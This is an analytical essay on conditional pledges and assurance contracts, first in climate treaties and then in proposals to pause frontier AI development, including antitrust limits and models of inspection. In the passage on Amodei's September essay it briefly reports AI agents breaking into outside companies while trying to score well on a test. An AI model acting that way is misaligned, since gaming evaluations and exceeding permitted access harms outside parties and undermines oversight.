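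Boadway, Song and Tremblay (2009), in *The Efficiency of Voluntary Pollution Abatement when Countries can Commit*, apply matching to pollution cuts by any number of countries. All countries announce their matching rates at the same time, then choose their cuts, and may afterwards trade emission quotas so that the cheapest cuts happen first. They assume that countries can commit and find the result efficient. They also point to refundable payments, such as Gerber and Wichardt's deposits, as another way for countries to bind themselves.

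Molina, Akçay and colleagues (2020), in *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements*, found two problems with this. The proof for the general case had gaps. The comparison also started from a world in which at least one country was polluting more than was in its own interest, so emissions would have fallen even without an agreement. They began from levels that no country wanted to change, and proved for two countries that matching lowers both countries' emissions and leaves both better off. The two matching rates end up reciprocal, such as 2 and 0.5. The question remained open for more than two countries.

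Molina and colleagues give two reasons to believe a country's promise to match its partner's cuts. First, treaties are binding in international law, and some governments have refused to accept binding climate targets, which suggests that governments take such commitments seriously. Second, a country that alone dropped its matching rate would lose by it, because its partner would then make smaller unconditional cuts. This holds only if the partner finds out in time to change its own cuts. If both countries are free to drop their rates, the announcements are not credible, and both end up where they would be without matching.

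### Letting each member name a condition

A matching rate applies the same sliding scale to everyone, whereas a conditional contribution mechanism lets each person state their own condition. A computer or organiser then works out the resulting contributions. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, studied the simplest form, "I am willing to contribute if at least k people contribute in total". Of the outcomes that satisfy everyone's condition, the mechanism chooses the one with the most contributors.

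*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) describes an experiment with this rule. Groups of five played 20 rounds. Each player had 10 points to keep or give, and each point given paid every member 0.6 points.

| Players who give | Each giver earns | Each non-giver earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 10 |
| 3 | 18 | 28 |
| 4 | 24 | 34 |
| 5 | 30 | |

Suppose three players will each give if two others do, and the remaining two refuse outright. The three give, and this is an equilibrium because if one of them withdrew, the other two would also stop giving and everyone would earn 10. But each refuser can safely switch to "only if all four others give", since a refuser earns 28 now and would earn 30 if everyone gave. Once both have switched, all five give.

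Reischmann and Oechssler call a message unexploitable if sending it can't lead someone to contribute and end up worse off than they are now. They proved that if people send only such messages, and change them only when doing so doesn't make them worse off, every stable outcome is efficient. In this game, that means four or five players contribute, so at most one can free-ride. Four is stable because the fifth player earns 34 by staying out.

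The experiment had 195 players. In 15 groups, everyone valued the good equally and knew it. In the other 24, each player had a one-in-five chance of not valuing it at all, and knew only their own value. In both settings, people who could make matching commitments gave significantly more than people in groups that simply chose whether to give. Most of the difference came in the last ten rounds, and the stable outcomes were the ones the theory predicted. The difference would have been much smaller in a single round, and most treaties allow only a few rounds.

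*The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) describes a mechanism in which people choose how much to contribute. Each person sends two messages of the form "I will contribute x units if in total y units are contributed". Suppose five states each cut emissions by 2 units now, and one of them would cut 4 if the others did the same. The second message lets it make that offer without withdrawing the promise that supports the present deal.

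*Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler 2026) extends this to promises with several parts, such as emission cuts and research spending. Each government binds itself, for example through a national law that takes effect if others act, and no central authority enforces the promises. The closest existing model is a compact among American states, under which they will award their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote only once the member states control a majority of the electors.

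When the mechanism is played once, it still has an equilibrium in which nobody does anything. Players leave this equilibrium only when the mechanism is repeated, and Oechssler has to assume that they treat the conditions announced after one round as a forecast for the next. He cites an experiment in which the mechanism worked for groups of 15. He and a colleague also used a version to raise more than €60,000 for Ukraine. Donors promised X euros on condition that at least X people promised at least X euros, so 100 people promising €100 each would bring in €10,000.

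### One number for everybody

Oechssler mentions two related proposals built around a carbon price. In *Price carbon — I will if you will* (2015), David MacKay, Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft argued that climate talks failed because each country negotiated its own target, which invites each to promise little. If countries instead negotiated a single price that all would charge for emissions, a country that argued for a higher price for itself would be arguing for a higher price for everyone.

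The example of the five states shows why this should help. Suppose each state names a number of units from 0 to 10, and all of them contribute the lowest number named. If the lowest number rises by one, each state contributes 1 more and gets 2 back, so no state can do better than to name 10. This is matching at a rate of 1, without the separate flat contributions.

A price has further advantages over an equal quantity. Each country makes the cuts that cost less than the price, so more of the cutting happens where it is cheap. Each government also keeps the revenue.

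Klaus Schmidt and Ockenfels tested the negotiating argument in an experiment published in 2021. Players with different costs and benefits negotiated contributions to a public good, and participation was voluntary. They cooperated much more when they negotiated one uniform commitment than when they negotiated individual commitments, as countries do under the Paris Agreement. The uniform commitment also did better than a common formula tailored to each player's situation, which was fairer in principle but gave players more to argue about.

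A drawback of the lowest-number rule is that it lets the least interested state set the common number. If one of the five gained only 0.1 from each unit, raising the common number by one would cost it 1 and bring it 0.5, so it would name zero. The others could leave it out or pay it to accept a higher number. With a carbon price, poorer countries would probably ask for such payments, and some of the haggling would return, this time over money.

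### Unequal states, false units and leakage

Unequal states also cause trouble for ordinary matching, because no uniform rate suits all five. The state that gains 0.1 per unit loses from every flat unit the others give once the rate is above one-sixth, but the others need a rate of at least 0.375 to make giving a flat unit worthwhile.

Süring and Weikard simulated agreements among twelve unequal world regions for 2020 to 2100. The members set a common matching rate, and any region could stay out.

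| Agreement | Regions that join | Emissions cut | Warming by 2100, compared with 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 10% | 3.7°C |
| Ordinary treaty without matching | Europe and "Rest of the World" | 15% | 3.6°C |
| Members match only members | None | 10% | 3.7°C |
| Members match only outsiders | United States and China | 24% | 3.4°C |
| Members match everyone | All twelve | 58% | 2.7°C |
| Best for the world as a whole | All twelve, by assumption | 93% | 1.9°C |

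In the simulation, matching everyone did far better than the ordinary treaty, but it is hard to imagine a government signing on the terms required. At the matching rate of 0.42, the United States, Europe and China would each have to remove more greenhouse gas than they would otherwise emit. Eight regions would make negative flat contributions, taking back part of what they owed in matches. China would end up with 49% less than with no agreement, and would stay only because it expected to do worse outside. The simulation is better evidence that the choice of whom to match matters than that matching would cut emissions by 58%.

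Matching also depends on measuring effort unit by unit. Molina and colleagues measure a country's cuts against what it would have emitted without an agreement, which nobody can observe once the agreement is in force. At a matching rate of 0.375, a state that reports one unit of already planned cuts as a new flat contribution spends nothing extra and draws 1.5 units from the others, worth 0.6 to it. If it really adds the unit, its net gain is zero. A treaty threshold that counts ratifications avoids this problem, though somebody must still check what the members do afterwards.

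Conditional offers made so far have been vague about what would trigger them. The European Union offered to raise its 2020 target from a 20% cut in emissions to 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts, and Australia made a similar offer. The Union never moved to 30%. Before the Paris conference, some countries said their full contribution would depend on the efforts of others, but according to Süring and Weikard none specified how much effort they required.

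States may be tempted not to match. In the five-state example, a state that skips its 6 units of matching after the others have delivered saves 6 and loses 2.4, so by Gerber and Wichardt's condition, deterring it would take a deposit of more than 3.6. Cheating spreads less easily under matching than under a threshold, since the others can respond by cutting a little less instead of abandoning the agreement.

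Leakage can also weaken matching. This is the shift of production to outsiders that helped make the Montreal Protocol's trade bans credible. With carbon, cheaper fuel can raise outsiders' emissions too. Suppose four of the five states match one another, and the outsider emits an extra 0.2 units for each unit they cut. The matching rate they need rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. If leakage exceeds 37.5%, the four lose by cutting emissions at any matching rate. Süring and Weikard's model does not include leakage.

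### When each works better

A threshold suits a good that is provided either in full or not at all. If the five states needed 50 units to get any benefit, a flat unit that drew in 1.5 more would produce none, so matching would give nobody a reason to start. A threshold also suits promises that are hard to divide or measure, such as a ban. It works best when the group is small and everyone can see that the others would abandon the effort if one refused.

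Matching suits a good that grows with each contribution, particularly if some members are likely to fall short for reasons of their own. It may also help when a natural threshold exists but nobody knows where it is. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, an expensive chip cost €1 and brought its giver only about €0.20. If each of the nine other players had added 0.45 of a chip for every chip given, that chip would have brought its giver just over €1. This is only a calculation, and the players would still have had to trust one another to match.

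Matching can also be combined with a threshold. Molina and colleagues suggest that a matching agreement should not take effect until every country has signed, so that no outsider can undo the members' cuts by emitting more. Members would still be free to choose how much to cut, but any one country could again block the agreement by refusing to sign.

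## Conditional pledges in frontier AI

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and, in China, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They face a choice much like that of the six countries, since each may prefer that everyone slow down yet fear being the only one to do it. During 2026 several of their leaders publicly supported slowing down, and some made their own restraint conditional on their rivals'. Few of their statements are specific enough to work as assurance contracts, because most leave out how many others must join, how much each would hold back, or who would check.

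### Stopping alone or only with others

The safety policy Anthropic published in September 2023 committed it to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic itself judged whether that had happened. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment, arguing that stopping alone while competitors continued would not make anyone safer. Its new policy promised a delay only if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

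On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development across the industry. Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the company wrote that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. If they do not, Anthropic carries on. The company thought a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and confirm that the others had stopped.

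This comes close to an assurance contract, but "expect" is weaker than "promise", and no institution yet exists to do the checking. Anthropic also acknowledged that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Its offer specified none of these, so a rival would not know what terms it was accepting.

The statement is some evidence of what kind of game Anthropic believes it is playing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the usual label, but a company that would slow down once the others did is in an assurance game. Verified conditional pledges could be enough to get such companies to slow down. They would not sway a rival that prefers to race while the others slow down, and a public statement is weak evidence of which type a company is.

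An unconditional appeal had already failed in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Felstead notes that the letter gathered tens of thousands of signatures but that no laboratory paused.

### Pledges by researchers and marchers

A May 2026 proposal would collect pledges from AI companies' staff rather than from the companies. Each researcher would promise to stop working on making models more capable for a set number of months if enough colleagues at each of the main laboratories promised the same. They could take leave, walk out, or work only on safety. A survey would first establish what terms researchers could accept.

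A website would then publish the number of pledges at each laboratory under labels such as "Org A", so that signers could see how close they were to the threshold without identifying their employers. If the numbers fell short, nobody would have to stop. The proposer thought that even a failed drive would undercut the argument that the industry can regulate itself.

The threshold protects researchers from walking out alone, but signing is still risky. The organisers would have to confirm that each signer worked at a laboratory, and the proposer knew of no risk-free way to check a work email address, so an employer might find out who had signed. Researchers on American H-1B work visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs, and those at Chinese laboratories may face closer attention from their government. The stakes are much higher than in Tabarrok's example of the walk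 to the town hall, but the effect is the same: a researcher who expects the drive to fail has a good reason not to sign.

The threshold would also have to cover the right laboratories. One estimate at the time put Meta and xAI two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long walkout that left them out would probably only change which company led. A walkout also slows a company only while it still needs its researchers, and it needs them less as AI does more of their work.

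Supporters of a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, have used a much less demanding pledge. The campaign around Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) asks people to promise to march in Washington if 100,000 people do the same. The organisers count the pledges and will not hold the march if there are too few. This condition removes the main fear, of travelling a long way to join an embarrassingly small crowd. The pledges are unenforceable, though, so fewer than 100,000 people might march even if the target is met.

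Many of the people needed for a walkout signed a milder statement in July 2026. In *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signers described companies and countries as under intense pressure not to slow down alone, but they did not promise to do anything if others acted. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

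### The September promises

On 12 September Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that he had changed his mind about the pace of development because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, while trying to score well on a test. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

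Only one of the three steps in his plan came with an immediate commitment. Anthropic promised that, whatever its rivals did, it would give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. The other two steps depend on cooperation. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

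Amodei proposed that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders confirm it. He thought that pausing had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If only American companies slow down and Chinese developers are six months behind, the Americans can give up at most six months in total before being overtaken.

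According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought the most feasible global deal would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thought it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on a "speed limit" for AI that improves itself.

Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but said the details needed working through. None of the three named a rate, a date or a condition, so the endorsements established little beyond agreement on a goal.

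David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged the companies that night to slow down without waiting for the government. If OpenAI and Anthropic didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour. The challenge has some force, since no law stops a company from slowing down by itself. But Sacks had spent the day promoting the argument that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. A company might refuse to go first for that same reason, so its refusal would be poor evidence of bad faith.

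Altman partly accepted the challenge. He said OpenAI would also take in embedded evaluators, and did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Days later, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI decided when to stop and restart, and the pause did not depend on anyone else's conduct. According to Axios, it had also paused training after the Hugging Face break-in. A company can evidently stop on its own to fix a particular fault, but eleven days is too short to test the fear that rivals would overtake it.

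On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of protection as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

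None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models. A signatory that breaks a "morally binding" pact risks nothing worse than embarrassment. Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its successors without people), and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic had taken first steps towards following this framework voluntarily. But Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not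 be built safely. This seems to conflict with the June statement, which listed a temporary pause among the things Anthropic expected to do if others did. The two are compatible if he was rejecting only an indefinite or unilateral pause, but a rival has reason to ask what Anthropic would do if it paused first.

### Why rivals can't simply agree

The ten households can legally agree to buy street lights together, but ten lighting companies that agreed to hold back their new lamps would be a cartel. Frontier developers are in the companies' position, because they compete to sell the models they would be agreeing to delay.

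Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few types "per se", without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause looks like such an agreement.

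Felstead shows how the legal risk changes with the design, using a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until everyone can resume safely. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is low because there is no agreement. If all of them sign a contract to pause, a court might condemn it per se. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. That would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

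The features that make a pause work, which are commitment, notification, verification and penalties for defectors, are also evidence that competitors have made an agreement. An assurance contract between AI companies would give an antitrust plaintiff the signatures, the threshold and the terms.

Conditional promises made in public, without a contract, may still pose an antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. On a 2004 call with investors, its chief executive had described how the company would stop undercutting its only rival if the rival did the same. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude. A conditional safety pledge has a very different purpose but the same form, because a company offers to compete less if its rivals do too.

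Safety may not be an accepted defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that courts might see catastrophic risks from AI differently, since most of the people at risk are not party to any sale. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general, who are not bound by federal promises of leniency.

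Felstead discusses two legal routes. The Justice Department and the FTC, which have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, could issue guidance on when safety agreements would be judged under the rule of reason. This would help, though guidance alone would not stop private lawsuits. An act of Congress requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a specified capability threshold would be cleaner, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Writing in June, he thought this less likely than guidance in the near term. Such a law would also remove the need for conditional pledges among the companies it covered, since all of them would have to comply.

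Altman's view that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption is consistent with Felstead's analysis on evaluators, because a company that admits them on its own has made no agreement with its rivals. The legal difficulty arises when companies want to slow down together.

### The dispute over stopping first

Some critics of the AI companies think that conditions on a pledge are just an excuse, and that a company which believes its product might kill everyone should stop making it regardless of what others do. The writer Scott Alexander named this position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Under SURA, the companies' employees should also quit, and countries should also stop unilaterally.

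Alexander favours a pause but opposes SURA. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on his blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter keeps proposing that America and China both stop training new models, while people go on using the existing ones. The opponent keeps replying that a unilateral pause would let China win. In the blog's *Open Thread 427*, Alexander complained that real debates rarely got beyond the false claim that a pause must be unilateral.

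Alexander's argument against SURA, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, involves two plans. Plan A is a global pause, which he considers best but unlikely. Plan C is the fallback, in which survival would depend on the companies most concerned with safety staying ahead. If those companies stop and their most worried employees resign, less careful companies will take the lead. He therefore favours working for Plan A without wrecking Plan C.

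Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander attacks the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Under Irving's plan, a leading company announces that it has stopped capabilities research and moves its staff to safety work and products. If other companies don't follow, it resumes training. The company can define the pause around its own teams, which is far easier than negotiating a definition with its rivals.

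Invented numbers can illustrate how such a pause compares with a conditional pledge. Suppose a company values a general slowdown at 100 and would lose 20 by pausing for a while if nobody followed. The pause is worth trying if it has more than a one in six chance of bringing the others along. A conditional pledge is worth trying at any chance of success, because the company loses nothing if the others ignore it. But the pause may be more persuasive because the company risks a loss. If the pause has a 40% chance of success and the pledge only 20%, the pause is worth 28 on average and the pledge 20. If both have a 20% chance, the pause is worth only 4 and the pledge is still worth 20. The comparison therefore depends on how rivals would react, which nobody has tested.

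Alexander would probably put the loss much higher than 20, because a careful company that gives up its lead might not get it back. Irving's plan lets the company resume, which limits that loss but doesn't remove it. Irving also denies that conditional pledges are easier to obtain, because honouring one requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, which companies rarely do. This is a good objection, but it also applies to his own plan, since before resuming the company must decide whether the others have followed.

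Mowshowitz disagrees with Alexander less about goals than about the likely effects of stopping and quitting. He accepts that a global pause may well fail and calls the need for a fallback Alexander's strongest point. He grants that an extreme version of SURA could damage the fallback. But he expects reasonable amounts of stopping and quitting to help both the pause and the fallback, partly because people who resign from a laboratory and raise the alarm get attention. He puts the burden of proof on those who keep building something that might kill everyone.

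Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin criticizes the fallback in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). In his description, the careful companies under Plan C race to widen their lead, pause together just before AI becomes dangerously capable, use the lead to work on safety, and release their model at the last moment before the others catch up. He argues that in practice this is the same as the openly nationalistic plan to win the race, because both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". Buterin appeals to a version of the golden rule, learned partly from Alexander's earlier essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He reasons that if every developer that thinks itself the most responsible speeds up, the result is a race.

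*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) gives Alexander's answer. He would most like a mutual pause that includes governments, and failing that, a pause among the companies most concerned with safety. If both fail, he does not think the next step is to press the better side to surrender, just as he wants every country to avoid war but would not ask Ukraine to lay down its arms. Pace instead compares joining the race to forming a militia to overthrow a government before drug cartels, which are already arming, can do it. The militia promises to restore democracy afterwards, but a government that stopped the cartels would be unlikely to reward it.

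These analogies differ mainly in whether the careful company defends people or endangers them. That depends on how much safer its AI would be, which no pledge can settle. Both camps would welcome a mutual pause but disagree about what a company should do while it waits for one. The table includes Irving's answer beside the pledges that companies and campaigners have made or proposed.

| Who pledges | What | On what condition | Who checks | If the condition fails |
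|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 (dropped February 2026) | Pause training | Its safeguards fall behind its models | Anthropic | Training continues |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | "Expects" to slow or pause | Other frontier developers verifiably do so | No institution yet | It carries on |
| Researchers (proposed May 2026) | Stop capabilities work for some months | Enough colleagues at each laboratory sign | The organisers | Nobody has to stop |
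| Marchers | March in Washington | 100,000 people pledge | The organisers | No march |
| Anthropic, then OpenAI, September 2026 | Admit embedded evaluators | None | The evaluators | Does not apply |
| Signers of the White House Accord | Four layers of controls and auditing | None | Outside auditors and company boards | Does not apply |
| A leading company (Irving's proposal) | Pause first | Others follow | The company | Training resumes |

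## Does the threshold model fit restraint that must be kept up?

Anthropic's offer to slow down if its rivals do, like the proposal for a researchers' walkout, borrows the logic of the dark street. Written out as premises, the argument that an assurance contract could secure restraint looks like this:

1. The benefit arrives once enough developers take part.
2. People know how many developers are enough and how much each must hold back.
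3. Somebody can list the developers who must take part.
4. Members can check whether the others are keeping their pledges.
5. Once enough members have joined, the good stays provided.

The street lights meet all five conditions, while restraint in AI meets some only partly and the last hardly at all. A pause lasts only as long as its members keep renewing it, whereas a bridge stays up even after the people who paid for it lose interest.

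### Does the benefit come in a lump?

A pause looks like a threshold good because one capable developer that carries on can create the danger the others are trying to avoid. But its benefit also grows with its length, since each extra month gives safety researchers another month to work. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind, with safety research making every later system less dangerous. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause lowers it to 29% if only the leader pauses and 27% if both do, so the follower's participation reduces the risk by only two percentage points in the first year. After that, the follower overtakes a leader that keeps pausing alone, while a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%.

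In this model, the lump appears only in long pauses. Even this result assumes that whichever country finishes first also ends the danger from the other, for example by intervening against it. If the follower finishes its own programme, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe. Gan took the starting risk from a scenario and does not present it as an estimate, so the comparisons are more informative than the absolute risk levels.

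### Which number to agree on

Counting signatures is easy, but an agreement also needs a limit on what the signatories may do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, argues that governments should set conservative limits because nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous. It also warns that limiting only computing power or only algorithms would let AI improve through the other. Negotiators can replace an unknown threshold with an agreed one, as with the number of payments for the street's lights, but they need to measure something that rises with the danger.

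In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. No laboratory would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but saw drawbacks. Loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a company could respect the limit and still make its models much more capable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, which tests AI models, reports that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure.

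Another option is to limit the computing power that companies spend on improving their models. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that experts would apply consistently and that companies couldn't escape by relabelling their work. Restricting the activities it covers should also slow progress. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three criteria, but it would also prevent companies from using their remaining chips for safety research and cut off outsiders' access to the models. They prefer a narrower definition that errs towards counting too much.

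### Who has to be inside

An agreement must cover every developer that could overtake its members before the agreement ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts China about seven months behind the United States. In the AI Futures Project scenario underlying Gan's model, a follower is four to eight months behind its leader.

A leader that halts may keep its lead for longer than this. Followers advance partly by copying the leader's methods, and the closer they get, the less there is left to copy. In a simple version of Gan's model, the time a follower needs to catch a halted leader is

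lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research. If copying contributes about four times as much, the catch-up time is twice the lead, so a six-month lead lasts a year and a three-month lead lasts six months. The factor of four isn't a measurement, though. Gan took both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the scenario, and worked out how much copying they imply.

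A pause of a few months could therefore leave out the trailing developers, but a pause of a year or two, the length Amodei thought would greatly reduce the risk, probably could not. No agreement can recall an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and modify, once copies are on thousands of computers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* expects that, if present trends continue, ordinary consumer computers will eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. A list of members makes sense only while training a frontier model takes a large data centre.

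The developers at the bottom of the list also have the least reason to sign. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive called for slowing it down. A freeze preserves the companies' existing order, so trailing companies may reasonably see it as a way to keep them behind.

### Seeing what rivals do

Inspectors can check whether a developer has kept a promise only if the promise is definite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 developers on whether they had committed to halt development when their safeguards fell short. None scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less. Meta, for instance, would stop only if a model "uniquely" enabled a threat, and xAI said only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. It would be hard to catch either company breaking such a promise.

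Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, can see much more than outsiders. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. But a conditional pledge has to convince rivals, and an evaluator may not be able to show them what it saw. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could speed up other developers. Rivals would have to take the evaluator's word, which is easier if the same evaluator works inside every member company.

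### The condition for staying

Suppose a pause is in force and each member decides every period whether to keep to it. Each member gains V per period from restraint and gives up c by taking part. A member that secretly resumes development saves c, still benefits from the others' restraint, and gains an extra g by getting ahead. The others notice after d periods and resume too, which ends the benefit of restraint for everyone. Members value a payoff one period away at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is the discount factor.

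A member that stays for good expects (V − c) / (1 − δ). A member that leaves gets V + g for d periods, which is worth (V + g)(1 − δ^d) / (1 − δ). Staying therefore pays if

V − c ≥ (V + g)(1 − δ^d)

Suppose V = 10, c = 3, g = 5 and δ = 0.95. The left side is then 7. The right side is 6.89 if the others need 12 periods to notice and 7.30 if they need 13, so staying is worthwhile with a lag of up to 12 periods but not with 13. If a period is a month, the members have a year to catch a cheat. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

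| Change to the example | Longest lag at which staying pays |
|---|---|
| None | 12 periods |
| Restraint is worth 20 per period instead of 10 | 22 |
| The leaver's extra gain is 10 instead of 5 | 8 |
| The leaver's extra gain is 20 | 5 |
| The pause has a 2% chance each period of ending for some other reason | 8 |
| The leaver keeps an advantage worth 3 per period after the others resume | 7 |
| The leaver keeps an advantage worth 7 per period | 0 |
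| The leaver destroys half the benefit of restraint for itself too | 23 |
| The leaver destroys at least four-fifths of it | No limit |

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is more stable the more it reduces the chance of catastrophe, because members then lose more by leaving. The second row fits this argument.

The rows about a lasting advantage show the trouble with refunds, which can return a household's $100 but not a company's lead. Suppose a company that is six months ahead pauses and learns a year later that a rival kept working in secret. It can start training again that afternoon, but it has lost its lead, and the rival may keep earning from the progress it made. If that advantage is worth as much per period as loyal members gain from the pause, leaving is profitable however quickly the others notice.

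The last two rows give the best reason for hope. The formula assumes that a leaver still enjoys the safety that the others' restraint provides. If the danger comes from the leaver's own new model, leaving gives up that safety, so a member that believes this will stay even without inspectors. Members are tempted to leave if they think only other people's AI is dangerous.

### Why the lag must shrink

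The formula also holds the leaver's gain constant, but chipmakers and data centres keep working during a pause in training. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, so a project that starts in secret later in the pause has more chips to work with. The follower would need 12 months to catch the frozen leader if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two, although the visible gap would be the same each time.

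Gan then considers how much inspection two countries would need to keep a pause. Each scores 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances while the other waits, the first scores 3.2 and the second 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country resumes and both score 1.0. A country that cheats with a probability p of being caught in time therefore expects 3.2 − 2.2p, which equals the 2.5 it would get from pausing when p is about 32%. A detection rate just above that would deter cheating, although about two-thirds of any attempts would still succeed.

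With 12 months in which to catch a cheat, inspection of that quality costs each country 0.86, less than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. When the window shrinks to 6.9 months, the cost reaches 1.5 and the countries would rather race. In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the inspection cost postpones this to month 31.8, and if the cost doubles, the pause never starts. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and the pause fails from the outset unless inspection costs less.

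These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. The shrinking window is a more robust result because it depends only on computing power continuing to grow. An agreement that also froze the number of chips would remove the cause of the shrinking, though governments would find such an agreement much harder to accept.

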